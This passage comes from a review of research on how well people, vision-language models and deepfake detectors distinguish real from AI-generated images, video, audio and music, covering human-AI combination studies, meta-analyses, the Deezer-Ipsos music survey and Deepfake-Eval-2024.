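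People's descriptions of their own habits were unreliable. Asked what they chose when they could not decide, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the news group said "AI-generated". The paper calls this a "crisis of trust". In the first test, however, the same people judged 78% of real pictures to be real but caught only 42% of synthetic ones, so they clearly leaned towards "real".

### Photographs of damaged goods

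People also submit pictures in disputes over refunds, insurance and faulty products. Tan and colleagues collected 200 real photographs of this kind, including cracked screens, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o wrote a description of each, and six image generators produced synthetic versions. Each of 136 adults without forensic training judged 20 pictures, half of them real. Four vision-language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400 pictures.

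People were right 64.8% of the time, leaving out the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure". They wrongly called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic. The models never did this in 800 judgements, but they missed most of the output of the better generators:

| Generator | Caught by people | People's d' | Caught by the four models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 1.84 | 97.6% |
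| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 1.32 | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 0.68 | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 0.43 | 14.8% |
| Flux 2 Max | 51.0% | 0.39 | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 0.33 | 5.9% |

People flagged close to 50% of the images from Flux 2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image, but only 35.8% of the real photographs, so they did notice something wrong with the best fakes, although not much. Tan and colleagues describe the results on these two generators as indistinguishable from chance because they are close to 50%. The d' column is based on the difference between how often people flagged fakes and how often they flagged real photographs.

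The paper also reports that the two Gemini models roughly matched people in overall accuracy, but the comparison is misleading because six-sevenths of the pictures the models saw were synthetic, compared with half of those that people saw. Balanced accuracy, which gives real and synthetic pictures equal weight, was 78.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 76.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 66% for the other two models, all above the 64.8% for people. When the researchers ranked the pictures by combining each answer with its stated confidence, three of the four models also separated real pictures from synthetic ones better than people did. The exception was Qwen3-VL, which scored 0.61 compared with 0.69 for people.

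The models' caution would help avoid accusing honest customers but would let most good forgeries through. Several models behaved differently in the portrait test. Qwen3-VL scored 87.1% on the portraits and 66.2% here, so a model's score on one kind of picture is a poor guide to its score on another. The portrait test also gave the models labelled examples, which this one did not.

The three specialised detectors did worst. UnivFD detected none of the 1,200 synthetic pictures, and the best detected 9.2%. All three classified at least 97.5% of the real pictures as real. Their threshold was fixed at 0.5, and some might have done better with a different one, but an operator facing an unfamiliar generator would not know which one to choose.

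People made their most distinctive mistakes on receipts. They called 51.3% of the real ones synthetic, citing creases, warping and uneven text, which are normal on thermal paper. Gemini 3 Flash did best on this category, with 90% accuracy. On the other hand, one participant called a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes synthetic because nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models called it real.

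### Which pictures are hard for both

Vision-language models tend to struggle with the same generators as people. In the portrait test, people caught 80.4% of ChatGPT-4o's faces and 88.9% of Imagen 3's, and 15 of the 19 models also did worse on ChatGPT-4o's. In the test on damaged goods, Qwen-Image-Plus was the easiest generator to detect and Gemini 3 Pro Image the hardest, for both people and models. This suggests that the models rely largely on visible faults, the same kind of evidence people use.

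The models' written reasons do not settle the question. Kim and colleagues found that models often mentioned over-smooth surfaces. When they did, their accuracy was 24 points higher than usual on synthetic portraits and 78 points lower on real photographs. Models that had answered "synthetic" tended to describe the picture as smooth whether or not the answer was right.

People and models can agree on which generators are hard but still differ on individual pictures. Tan and colleagues compared how often people and models were right on the same pictures. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual models, and 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. Part of this gap is probably noise, since people gave only about two or three judgements per picture, which is a rough measure of how hard a picture is.

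Pictures that people find hard to judge may not be hard for a specialised detector. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, recorded how 50 people judged pictures from 27 generators, then selected the synthetic pictures that people had confidently taken for real or had taken unusually long to judge. Their detector, also called MIRROR, scored 89.5% on this selection and 89.6% on the full test, so the pictures people struggled with were no harder for it. The detector builds an approximation of each picture from patterns learned only from real photographs, then examines the difference between the two.

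The paper reports that MIRROR beat both ordinary participants and computer vision specialists on the full test. It came close to, but did not beat, people who specialise in detecting synthetic images. Most of these experiments, by contrast, tested students or volunteers with little or no training.

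## Experiments that combine human and machine judgement

People and detectors often fail on different items. Warren and colleagues found that human and detector errors on speech overlapped only slightly, and Ouajdi and colleagues found that listeners could correct some of a detector's mistakes on everyday sounds. A person and a detector working together might therefore do better than either alone, depending on how much their errors differ and who settles their disagreements.

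### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose two judges each label 80% of clips correctly. When they agree, their answer stands. When they disagree, the more confident judge decides.

Suppose a person and a detector each classify 80% of clips correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of clips (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4%. They disagree on the other 32%, and one of them must be right because a clip is either real or synthetic. If the more confident judge is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, following that judge whenever they disagree gives an accuracy of 88% (64% + 24%).

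Now suppose the two judges are wrong on the same 20% of clips. They never disagree, so the confidence rule is never used, and the pair scores 80%, the same as each judge alone.

Combining two judges helps only if they make different errors, but that alone is not enough. If the more confident judge is no more likely to be right, the pair with unrelated errors also scores only 80%. When confidence is a good guide, though, the more confident judge can realistically be right in three-quarters of disagreements. If both judges' impressions follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, the one whose impression lies further from the cut-off is right in about 76% of disagreements.

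Combining human and machine judgement is less likely to improve accuracy when one is much more accurate than the other. In Müller and Choong's speech game, people were right 68.7% of the time and the detector 94.5%. If their errors were unrelated, the detector would be right in about 89% of their disagreements. A rule for choosing between them would then have to be right in more than 89% of disagreements to beat the detector alone.

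Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how similar people's and machines' judgements are on a related task, naming the objects in 4,800 pictures with added visual noise. The underlying scores of a person and a neural network correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. A person paired with a network therefore usually did better than two people or two networks, though not always better than two people when the network was AlexNet, an old and weak design.

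Combining human and machine judgement can also reduce accuracy when the two share evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and a machine that each hold some pieces of evidence, a few of them in common. An ideal reasoner always gains from the machine's advice, unless the reasoner already has all of the machine's evidence. A person who overlooks the overlap counts the shared evidence twice. By the paper's formula, someone who is right 80% of the time falls to 78.6% after giving full weight to a machine that is right 70% of the time and has no evidence the person lacks.

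Researchers combine human and machine judgement in two main ways. Either a person sees the machine's verdict and then decides, or the person and the machine judge separately and a formula merges their answers.

### People shown a detector's prediction

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) compared 15,016 people with the program that won the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that 2,116 teams entered in 2019 and 2020. The program looked for altered faces in a sample of still frames. Forgeries and detectors have changed since, but few later experiments show as clearly what people do with a detector's prediction.

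In the first experiment, 5,524 people saw a deepfake next to the original video and said which was fake. Of the 882 who judged at least ten pairs, 82% scored higher than the program's 65%. The comparison favors people because the program's score was measured on other videos, shown one at a time. A judge that scores 65% on single videos, with no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", would score about 71% on pairs.

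In the second experiment, which is a fairer test, 9,492 participants watched videos one at a time and moved a slider to show how sure they were. Most of the videos came from a set of 50, half of them fake. The 304 paid participants were right 66% of the time, and the volunteers who found the website themselves were right 69% of the time. The program scored 80% on the same 50 videos.

The paper's claim that people and the program are similarly accurate holds only for people's averaged answers. The paid participants' averaged answers were right on 76% of the videos, and the volunteers' on 80%. Only 13% of the paid participants beat the program on their own.

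The program and the crowd mostly made different mistakes. The program was wrong or undecided on ten of the 50 videos, and the crowd was right on eight of those. The paid crowd was wrong on 12 videos, so an overlap of two is about what chance would produce if the errors were unrelated. Real videos with two people in them often confused the program but not the participants, while the program did slightly better on grainy, blurry or dark footage.

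After each answer, participants saw the program's estimate of the probability that the video was fake, and they could revise their own. They spent a median of three seconds on this and changed their confidence in 24% of trials. The paid participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%.

Groh and colleagues write that people who saw the program's prediction were more accurate than either people or the program alone. This is true of the crowd, because the average of the participants' revised answers was more accurate than both at every threshold. But individual participants who had seen the prediction were still, on average, seven percentage points less accurate than the program, so they would have done better by copying it.

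### Upside-down faces

Groh and colleagues also tested whether people's special skill with faces helps them spot deepfakes. They turned some videos upside down, misaligned the top and bottom halves of the faces in others, and put a black bar over the eyes in a third group. All three changes reduced the paid participants' accuracy, by four to just over six percentage points. The program's accuracy did not measurably fall with the misaligned faces or the black bars, but it fell by 12 points on the upside-down videos.

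Turning a face upside down is a standard way to disrupt how people recognise faces. Here it reduced the program's accuracy almost three times as much as people's, even though the program has no human-like face processing. The program had probably seen few upside-down faces in training. The paid participants judged upside-down fakes as accurately as upright ones and lost accuracy only on real videos, so part of the effect on people may be that odd-looking videos seem fake.

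Misaligning the faces and covering the eyes provided better evidence, since both made people miss more fakes but did not affect the program. These results fit the idea that people judge a face as a whole, but also a simpler explanation, that people look for faults around the eyes and the program relies on other parts of the image.

### When people follow a wrong verdict

People who are shown a detector's verdict may over-rely on it, accepting it even when it is wrong. The clearest cases in Groh and colleagues' experiment were deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which the program gave a 2% and an 8% chance of being fake, respectively. After participants saw those figures, the share who identified the Kim video as fake fell from 56% to 34%, and the share for the Putin video from 70% to 55%.

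Both videos had altered lip movements, whereas the program had been trained on swapped faces. People could also consider whether Putin would speak English or say such a thing. The program was therefore most confident and least accurate on unfamiliar material, where people most needed to rely on their own judgement.

Agreement between a person and a program can also mislead. *PITCH* (2024) tests suspicious callers by setting them challenges, and a program then helps a person judge the audio. This help raised people's accuracy from 72.6% to 79.4%, but people became more confident whenever the program agreed with them, whether or not they were right. If the person and the program had both responded to the same flaw in the sound, their agreement added little evidence. This is the double counting that Kong and colleagues describe.

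Telling people how often a detector errs changes which verdicts they believe. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, showed 400 people faces with verdicts from two supposed detectors, one said to mislabel 3% of real pictures as synthetic and the other 30%. Neither detector existed, and the verdicts attributed to each were right on half the pictures. People became more willing to believe a detector's "real" verdicts after learning that it mislabels real pictures as synthetic.

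That is sensible if the detector tends to answer "synthetic", because it would then miss few fakes. But participants knew only the false alarm rate. If two detectors miss equal numbers of fakes, the one with more false alarms gives slightly less reliable "real" verdicts. A label that states both error rates would help people judge how far to trust a "real" verdict.

People also ignore good advice from AI models. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) covers a related task, telling lies from truthful statements. Participants who saw the verdicts of a model that was 90% accurate were only 76% accurate.

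### Does the pair beat the better judge?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks included diagnosis, forecasting and writing.

The combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. Against whichever party was better, it lost by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which party that was:

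| Comparison with the better party alone | Effect of combining, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. They compare two of the three tasks in a study that used the same design for each. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

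If the pattern holds for synthetic media, a detector's verdict should help most where people already do better than the detector, and human input should mostly worsen the results of a detector that is far more accurate than people. The paid participants in the deepfake experiment fit this, since their score with the program's help fell between their unaided score and the program's. However, the experiments varied enormously, so their average is only a rough guide to any one task.

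Explanations and confidence figures from the AI made no reliable difference in the pooled results, possibly because people rarely had a chance to learn how useful they were. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants were told the right answers. Among experiments in which the AI explained itself, the combination tended to do better than the better of the human or the AI alone when people got this feedback (+0.30), and clearly did worse when they did not (−0.31).

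None of those studies varied feedback on its own, so something else about them may explain the difference. Feedback is also hard to supply outside an experiment. People who scroll past a synthetic picture usually don't learn that it was synthetic, though someone who wrongly trusts a cloned voice may find out.

More than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis showed people the AI's output before they made the final decision. The poor average result is therefore very little evidence about how well it works to combine judgements that people and AI make separately.

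### Benchmark clips and home videos

In early 2025 a US judge asked a group at Northwestern University to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. He sent them a real video, shot outdoors with a moving camera, and the detectors they tried could not identify the fakes they made from it. This led to an experiment on combining separate human and machine judgements, which Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian published in March 2026 as *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*.

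The researchers used two sets of 1,000 videos, and half the videos in each set were fake. The first set came from DF40, a benchmark of YouTube clips in which most people face the camera. For the second, CharadesDF, volunteers used their own devices to film themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers made the fakes by swapping faces with publicly available tools.

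A hundred people judged each set, 60 videos apiece, so each video had about six human judges. The team also trained 32 detector designs on three collections, which gave 95 working detectors. For each video, they merged the scores within each group into one, giving more weight to judges who had done well on the other videos. To combine people and detectors, they took the simple average of the two group scores.

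The "confident errors" in this table are scores that missed the truth by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly fake):

| Judge | DF40, correct | CharadesDF, correct | DF40, confident errors | CharadesDF, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, average | 74.3% | 78.4% | 19.0% | 17.1% |
| One detector, average | 61.0% | 53.7% | 27.9% | 31.7% |
| People merged | 89.0% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
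| Detectors merged | 86.9% | 60.7% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| People and detectors merged | 94.1% | 92.4% | 0% | 0% |

On DF40, combining human and machine judgements gave an area under the curve of 0.988, compared with 0.952 for people alone and 0.949 for detectors alone. Two judges this good with unrelated errors would reach about 0.990 together. The combined result came close to that, which is strong evidence that people and detectors were using different information on these clips.

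On the home videos, the detectors performed close to chance, and people alone were as accurate as people and detectors combined. Even ideal weights could have raised the area under the curve only from 0.979 to about 0.982. Postiglione and colleagues conclude that detection in amateur footage in particular requires people and AI to work together, but their results support using several people without the detectors.

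They also stress that the combination made no confident errors. Much of this comes from the averaging. On DF40, the merged human score was never off by more than 0.85, so averaging it with a constant 0.5, which carries no information, would also have brought every error below 0.7.

No video produced a confident error from both people and detectors, but this means little. On DF40, people made 19 such errors and the detectors made one, so the two groups' errors would almost never fall on the same video by chance. The kinds of error are more informative. Across the two sets, people mistook a deepfake for a real video in 22 of their 27 confident errors, while the detectors mistook a real video for a deepfake in all eight of theirs.

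The average detector was a weak baseline because two of the three training collections were several years old. Results on DF40 also varied widely between detectors, so the best single detector may have come much closer to human performance there. The weights also depended on correct answers for the test videos, which nobody has for new material.

Most of the gain came from combining several people's answers, which added about 14 points on both sets. Adding the detectors contributed five points on DF40 and none on the home videos. Combining answers also helped with speech. In *Warning*, individual listeners had an area under the curve of about 0.75, and the average of their separate answers reached about 0.95.

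### Advice compared with separate judgements

A test of the two designs has to hold the people, the items and the machine constant. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did this with data from ten earlier experiments, including the deepfake experiment by Groh and colleagues. The others covered tasks such as skin cancer diagnosis and judging news headlines.

To combine separate judgements, they used a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the machine each judge the item without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also does not see the machine's answer, decides. The researchers used the answers people had given without help to calculate how often this rule would have been right.

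The tree outperformed people who saw the machine's advice on all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer. When the machine disagreed with them, they switched in only 34% of cases where it was right and kept their answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These rates imply that people got about 14% of all judgements wrong by ignoring good advice and under 3% wrong by following bad advice.

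The tiebreaker sided with the machine in 71% of the disagreements where the machine was right, and in 53% of those where it was wrong. In signal detection terms, with "the machine is right" as the signal, neither the tiebreaker (d' of about 0.48) nor people with advice (about 0.43) were good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. But people with advice leaned strongly against the machine (c of about 0.63), while the tiebreaker leaned towards it (−0.31). The tiebreaker did better mainly because of this lean, since the machine was right in about three-fifths of the disagreements.

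By the same figures, the tree did only about as well as following the program every time. For the deepfake videos, where people were right 66% of the time and the program 80%, the paper's formula gives the tree a score of about 79% if their errors are unrelated. People given advice reached 73%. The tree also needs a second person for between a fifth and a half of the items.

The tree's tiebreaker also limits it. In 16 further conditions where the machine explained its advice, the tree won 11, roughly tied two and lost three. All three losses were on fake hotel reviews, which people judged correctly only 51% of the time.

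The evidence favours keeping the judgements separate, though the direct comparison used only one set of synthetic media and nobody has yet repeated it with cloned voices or generated music. Work on other tasks also supports keeping them separate. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, on more than 2,100 simulated medical cases, mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors.

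Averaging graded scores should do better than a yes/no vote when one party is stronger, because a formula can give that party more weight. But a detector's accuracy on familiar material is a poor basis for setting the weights. The detectors in *Warning* separated real from fake speech perfectly when the test resembled their training data. On unfamiliar speech their area under the curve was 0.25, so they usually rated real clips as more suspicious than fakes. If their errors were unrelated to the listeners', giving such a detector equal weight would have lowered the crowd's 0.95 to roughly 0.75, about the level of one listener.

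## Meta-analyses and opinion-poll tests

The Florida students correctly judged 49% of the faces they saw, while people in their 20s correctly judged 88.5% of Kim and Kim's portraits. A meta-analysis combines results as different as these into one figure by taking a weighted average of many studies.

### Fifty-six papers and one average

Diel and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Each paper tested people on material that a generative model had made to pass as real, and the pool includes generated text. Here are the average accuracies, with confidence intervals (the range of averages that fits the data):

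| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

The paper describes performance as "consistently at chance level" because every interval includes 50%, but that doesn't show that people were guessing. The overall interval reaches 62%, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.6 for a judge with no bias toward answering "real" or "fake". The interval for sound is so wide that listeners could be mislabeling most clips or getting most of them right.

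The large number of participants does little to narrow the confidence interval. If all 86,155 had taken one test and given one answer each, the interval would extend about a third of a point either side of the average. It actually extends more than six points either side, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between the studies. With 67 results, an interval that wide probably means their standard deviation is more than 20 points. Balanced accuracy seldom falls far below 50%, so such a wide spread suggests that the pool mixes balanced scores with scores on fakes alone.

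The other main result is an odds ratio of 0.64, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.79. Diel and colleagues convert this into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake and call it worse than chance. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and the odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A ratio of 0.64 corresponds to 39% only if the comparison is with a 50% chance of being right. If the ratio instead compares fakes with real items, then with an overall accuracy of 55.5% it is consistent with about 50% accuracy on fakes and 61% on real items.

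Even the 39% would not show that people do worse than guessing. A group that catches 39% of fakes and scores 55.5% on an even mix must accept about 72% of the real items. Its d' is about 0.3 and its c about 0.43, so it perceives a little and leans towards "real". Depending on the design of the study, the same group could produce any of these scores:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Half real, half synthetic | 55.5% |
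| Synthetic items only | 39% |
| Four real items for every synthetic one | 65% |
| Pairs of one real and one synthetic item | 58% |

An average that takes the percentage from each paper treats these as four levels of ability.

Pooling also hides differences between generators. The searches ended in October 2024, so the pool excludes the 2025 and 2026 experiments, and the older papers used whatever generators their authors had. Newer generators aren't always harder to detect, since StyleGAN2's faces fooled people more than portraits from the much newer ChatGPT-4o did. Even an average within one study can mislead. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) describes an experiment by Högemann and colleagues in which 104 adults correctly identified 63.7% of generated pictures of landscapes and buildings as generated, but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev.

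Diel and colleagues also averaged 15 results from attempts to improve detection and got 65.1% (interval 55.2% to 74.5%). Unlike the main average, this is clearly above 50%. But the 15 results cover different kinds of help, including training with feedback, advice from a detector and "caricatures" that exaggerate a deepfake's distortions. Someone who copies a detector's answer has not become better at seeing fakes. If the two averages came from separate samples, a gap of 9.6 points would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the pooled figures alone are weak evidence that the help worked.

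### A second average, for still faces

In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 51 experiments from 36 studies, in which all 13,197 participants judged still pictures of faces. Average accuracy was 56.1%, and they concluded that people perform above chance.

The two meta-analyses reach opposite headline conclusions from almost the same accuracy figure. Stockner and colleagues' 56.1% lies well inside Diel and colleagues' interval for images. The conclusions probably differ because Stockner and colleagues' estimate is more precise, as they had nearly three times as many results on images and kept to one kind of picture. For a judge with no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", 56.1% means a d' of about 0.3, which is better than chance but of little practical use.

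Participants were significantly more accurate on real faces than on synthetic ones, so they leaned towards answering "real". Both overall accuracy and the size of this gap varied with the year of publication, study quality, type of deepfake and how participants gave their answers. Experiments that tried to improve detection averaged 62.2% accuracy.

Conclusions also depend on which studies are included. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found only nine studies of photorealistic faces and cites five of them as showing near-chance performance. It concludes that people cannot reliably recognise high-quality deepfakes without support. This fairly summarises those five studies, but they are a much smaller sample than the 36 in the meta-analysis.

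### Reviews that declined to average

Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies published up to December 2023. They did not pool the results because they judged the studies' designs and measures too varied. They included only imitations of existing people, mostly videos with swapped faces or altered lip movements, and excluded wholly invented faces and voices.

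When researchers asked participants directly whether an item was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.4%. When researchers never mentioned manipulation and waited to see whether participants would bring it up, detection rates ranged from 0% to 83.5%. Averaging the two kinds of study together would mix up what people can perceive with what they happen to mention.

The review also uses "false positive" in two opposite senses. In its list of measures, the term means a real item called fake, but in a passage on blended faces it means a fake called real.

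Eight of the studies compared people with software, and the results were mixed. Korshunov and Marcel found that people separated real from fake videos better than a neural network did, with an area under the curve of 0.875 against 0.740. On a different set of videos, from the Trusted Media Challenge, Chen and colleagues measured 0.870 for people and 0.985 for the best program. Kramer and colleagues found that software scored 68.4% on faces blended from two people's photographs, while the best person scored 64%. Salini and HariKiran reported more than 90% for software on videos that about 70% of people failed to recognise as fake, though each person saw only three pairs.

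Somoray and colleagues conclude that people perform about as well as detection software. The evidence doesn't really support a tie, because the software was more familiar with the test material in some tests than in others. The network that lost to Korshunov and Marcel's participants had trained on a collection from Google but was tested on videos from DFDC. The program that won in Chen and colleagues' test was probably built for the collection it was tested on. Familiarity with the generator also decided much of the outcome in the newer head-to-head tests.

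In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, turning faces upside down reduced the program's performance more than people's. The review also gets this result wrong, reporting that the program's performance was unaffected.

The review is more specific about training than either meta-analysis. Offering money and warning people about the dangers of deepfakes made no difference to accuracy. Written tips failed in two studies and helped in a third that also gave feedback after each answer. Participants who took a lecture course with examples or a short module with example videos did better than a control group. None of the experiments followed up with participants later, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

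Ramos's review covers 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026, most of them on text, and gives no pooled average. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 language instructors judging translations, to 100%, for two poetry experts judging poems. Ramos concludes that people are generally no more reliable than chance, partly because 17 of the studies reported something similar. But Ramos also calculates that in two of those 17 studies, people scored clearly above 50% in at least one condition. One of the two is Barrington and colleagues' test of cloned voices. Accuracy was above 50% in all three studies of voices.

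The intervals behind these counts are also too wide because Ramos treats the number of judges as the sample size. Eight reviewers who each read many abstracts therefore count as eight observations. With so few observations, even quite good judges would appear to be guessing.

### What the three reviews agree on

The reviews by Diel, Stockner and Somoray and their colleagues all found that people do poorly on average and that results vary between studies by far more than the average differs from chance. An average of 55% or 56% therefore summarizes these experiments but is a bad prediction for any particular generator or audience. All three reviews also found higher accuracy in at least some experiments that tried to help people, though the help took many forms and the evidence covers only the short term.

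The evidence that people lean towards judging media "real" is less consistent. Both meta-analyses point to this bias, but in one of the studies Somoray and colleagues cite, people recognised 91.3% of face swaps and only 78.6% of real videos. People do have some ability to tell real from synthetic media. Stockner and colleagues found above-chance performance, and the direct tests in Somoray and colleagues' review averaged at least 57.6%.

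The agreement is also weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Diel and colleagues covered studies of every medium up to October 2024, so they probably included many of the experiments in the other two.

### Three rock songs and 9,000 people

In November 2025 the French music streaming company Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people could not tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music. The polling firm Ipsos had surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in eight countries from 6 to 10 October. Participants heard three tracks, two synthetic and one human, and said whether each was fully AI-generated. CBS News' *People can't tell AI-generated music from real thing anymore, survey shows* reported that telling the two apart had become "nearly impossible".

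Deezer's announcement does not explain what counted as failing, but O'Brien (2025) reports in the Verge article *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants had to get all three tracks right. The 97% therefore includes anyone who got two right.

This is a hard test even for a good listener. A person who is right about 80% of tracks gets three out of three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The headline result also doesn't show what share of all answers were correct. Deezer's announcement gives no results for the separate tracks, so the share could be anywhere from 3%, if everyone who failed got none right, to 68%, if they all got two right.

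Only 3% of the 9,000 participants, about 270 people, identified all three tracks correctly, which is fewer than chance would predict. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, or 12.5%, so about 1,125 people would have passed by guessing. Bad luck can't explain a shortfall of that size, so something must have pushed many participants towards the same wrong answers.

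A shared tendency to call tracks human would be enough to explain why so few people got all three right. Suppose listeners hear no difference and call any track human 80% of the time. They are right about the human track 80% of the time and about each synthetic track 20% of the time, so they get all three right 3.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2). Participants may also have assumed that only one of the three tracks was synthetic, and anyone who did would have failed even if they could hear the difference.

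Alternatively, people may have heard a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion, as they did with the ChatGPT faces they took for photographs. O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. Several said that one song was so obviously AI-generated that it had to be a trap, so they called it real. One person got all three right, and 43% of the 30 individual answers were correct. O'Brien presents this as much less dire than 97%, but it is still below the 50% expected from guessing, and 30 answers are too few to conclude more.

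The answer options matter too, but Deezer's announcement does not list them. If participants could also choose "don't know", guessing at random among the three options would get all three answers right only 3.7% of the time, and the shortfall would almost disappear.

The Ipsos poll can't support a claim about music in general. It surveyed a large sample that matched the population of each country, but it played them only three tracks. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), so every judgement of human music in the poll was about that one recording. For about the same cost, Ipsos could have drawn each person's three tracks at random from several hundred and reported the error rates on real and synthetic tracks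 separately. Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment used many more songs, and its listeners did no better than guessing only when the songs were paired at random.

The listening test may also have affected the opinions that Ipsos collected. Participants took it first and apparently learned the outcome, since 71% said the result surprised them and 52% were uncomfortable that they could not tell the difference. Failing the test may have made participants more likely to agree that services should clearly label fully AI-generated music, as 80% then did. Asking a random half of the sample the opinion questions first would have shown whether the order mattered.

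Deezer has a commercial interest in showing that listeners can't recognise AI music, because it sells a tool that detects it. Its announcement promoted the tool, for which it had already applied for two patents, and it put the technology on sale in January 2026 (Deezer, 2026). Reuters' *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) reported a first major customer on the same day. Deezer's interest doesn't make the 97% figure false, but it may help explain why the company led with the harshest way of scoring the test.

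A second survey of 9,000 people followed in November 2026. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people have some. If both figures described the same people, at least 31% would be wrong about their own playlists. But the 74% comes from a survey and the 57% from Deezer's records, so they may describe different people. Those records also presumably rely on Deezer's detector, so real tracks that it wrongly flags could inflate the 57%.

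## Detectors outside the laboratory

Deezer's figures on its users' playlists depend on a detector that must classify whatever people upload. Most published detector scores come from collections that researchers assembled, with known generators and fairly clean files. Files in circulation have often been through several apps, and their generator may be unknown.

### Deepfakes that somebody had already suspected

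*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of detectors on media circulating online. Its dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit suspicious media. The researchers added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated, and kept only images and videos with photorealistic faces.

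People submit items they cannot judge by eye, so many of the real items had already looked suspicious to somebody, which makes the test harder than a random sample of social media. The collection is a good sample of what a detection service receives, but not of what people see while scrolling.

Chandra and colleagues ran three openly available detectors for each medium, without retraining them, and compared the results with the detectors' scores on their original test data. They also tested 22 models from seven companies, in the versions current in December 2024. These are areas under the curve:

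| Medium | Open detectors, original tests | Open detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial system, Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives the fall in the open detectors' scores as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Its table matches the audio and image figures but gives about 41% for video. The percentages also understate the fall, because a detector that drops from 1.00 to 0.51 has lost about half its score but nearly all its ability to tell real from fake.

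Several of the detectors failed by giving the same answer to almost everything. An image detector called UFD flagged 99.9% of the fakes and 99% of the real pictures as fake. Tan and colleagues tested the same design, under the name UnivFD, on photographs of damaged goods, and it flagged none of the synthetic pictures.

The commercial systems did much better. The best were right on 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images. The image system caught 71% of the fakes and, judging by its other published rates, flagged only about 1% of the real pictures. The audio result is probably inflated, because some of the labels depended partly on ratings from commercial audio detectors. When the researchers could not trace a recording's origin, they labelled it fake only if it had some other sign of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had also rated it fake.

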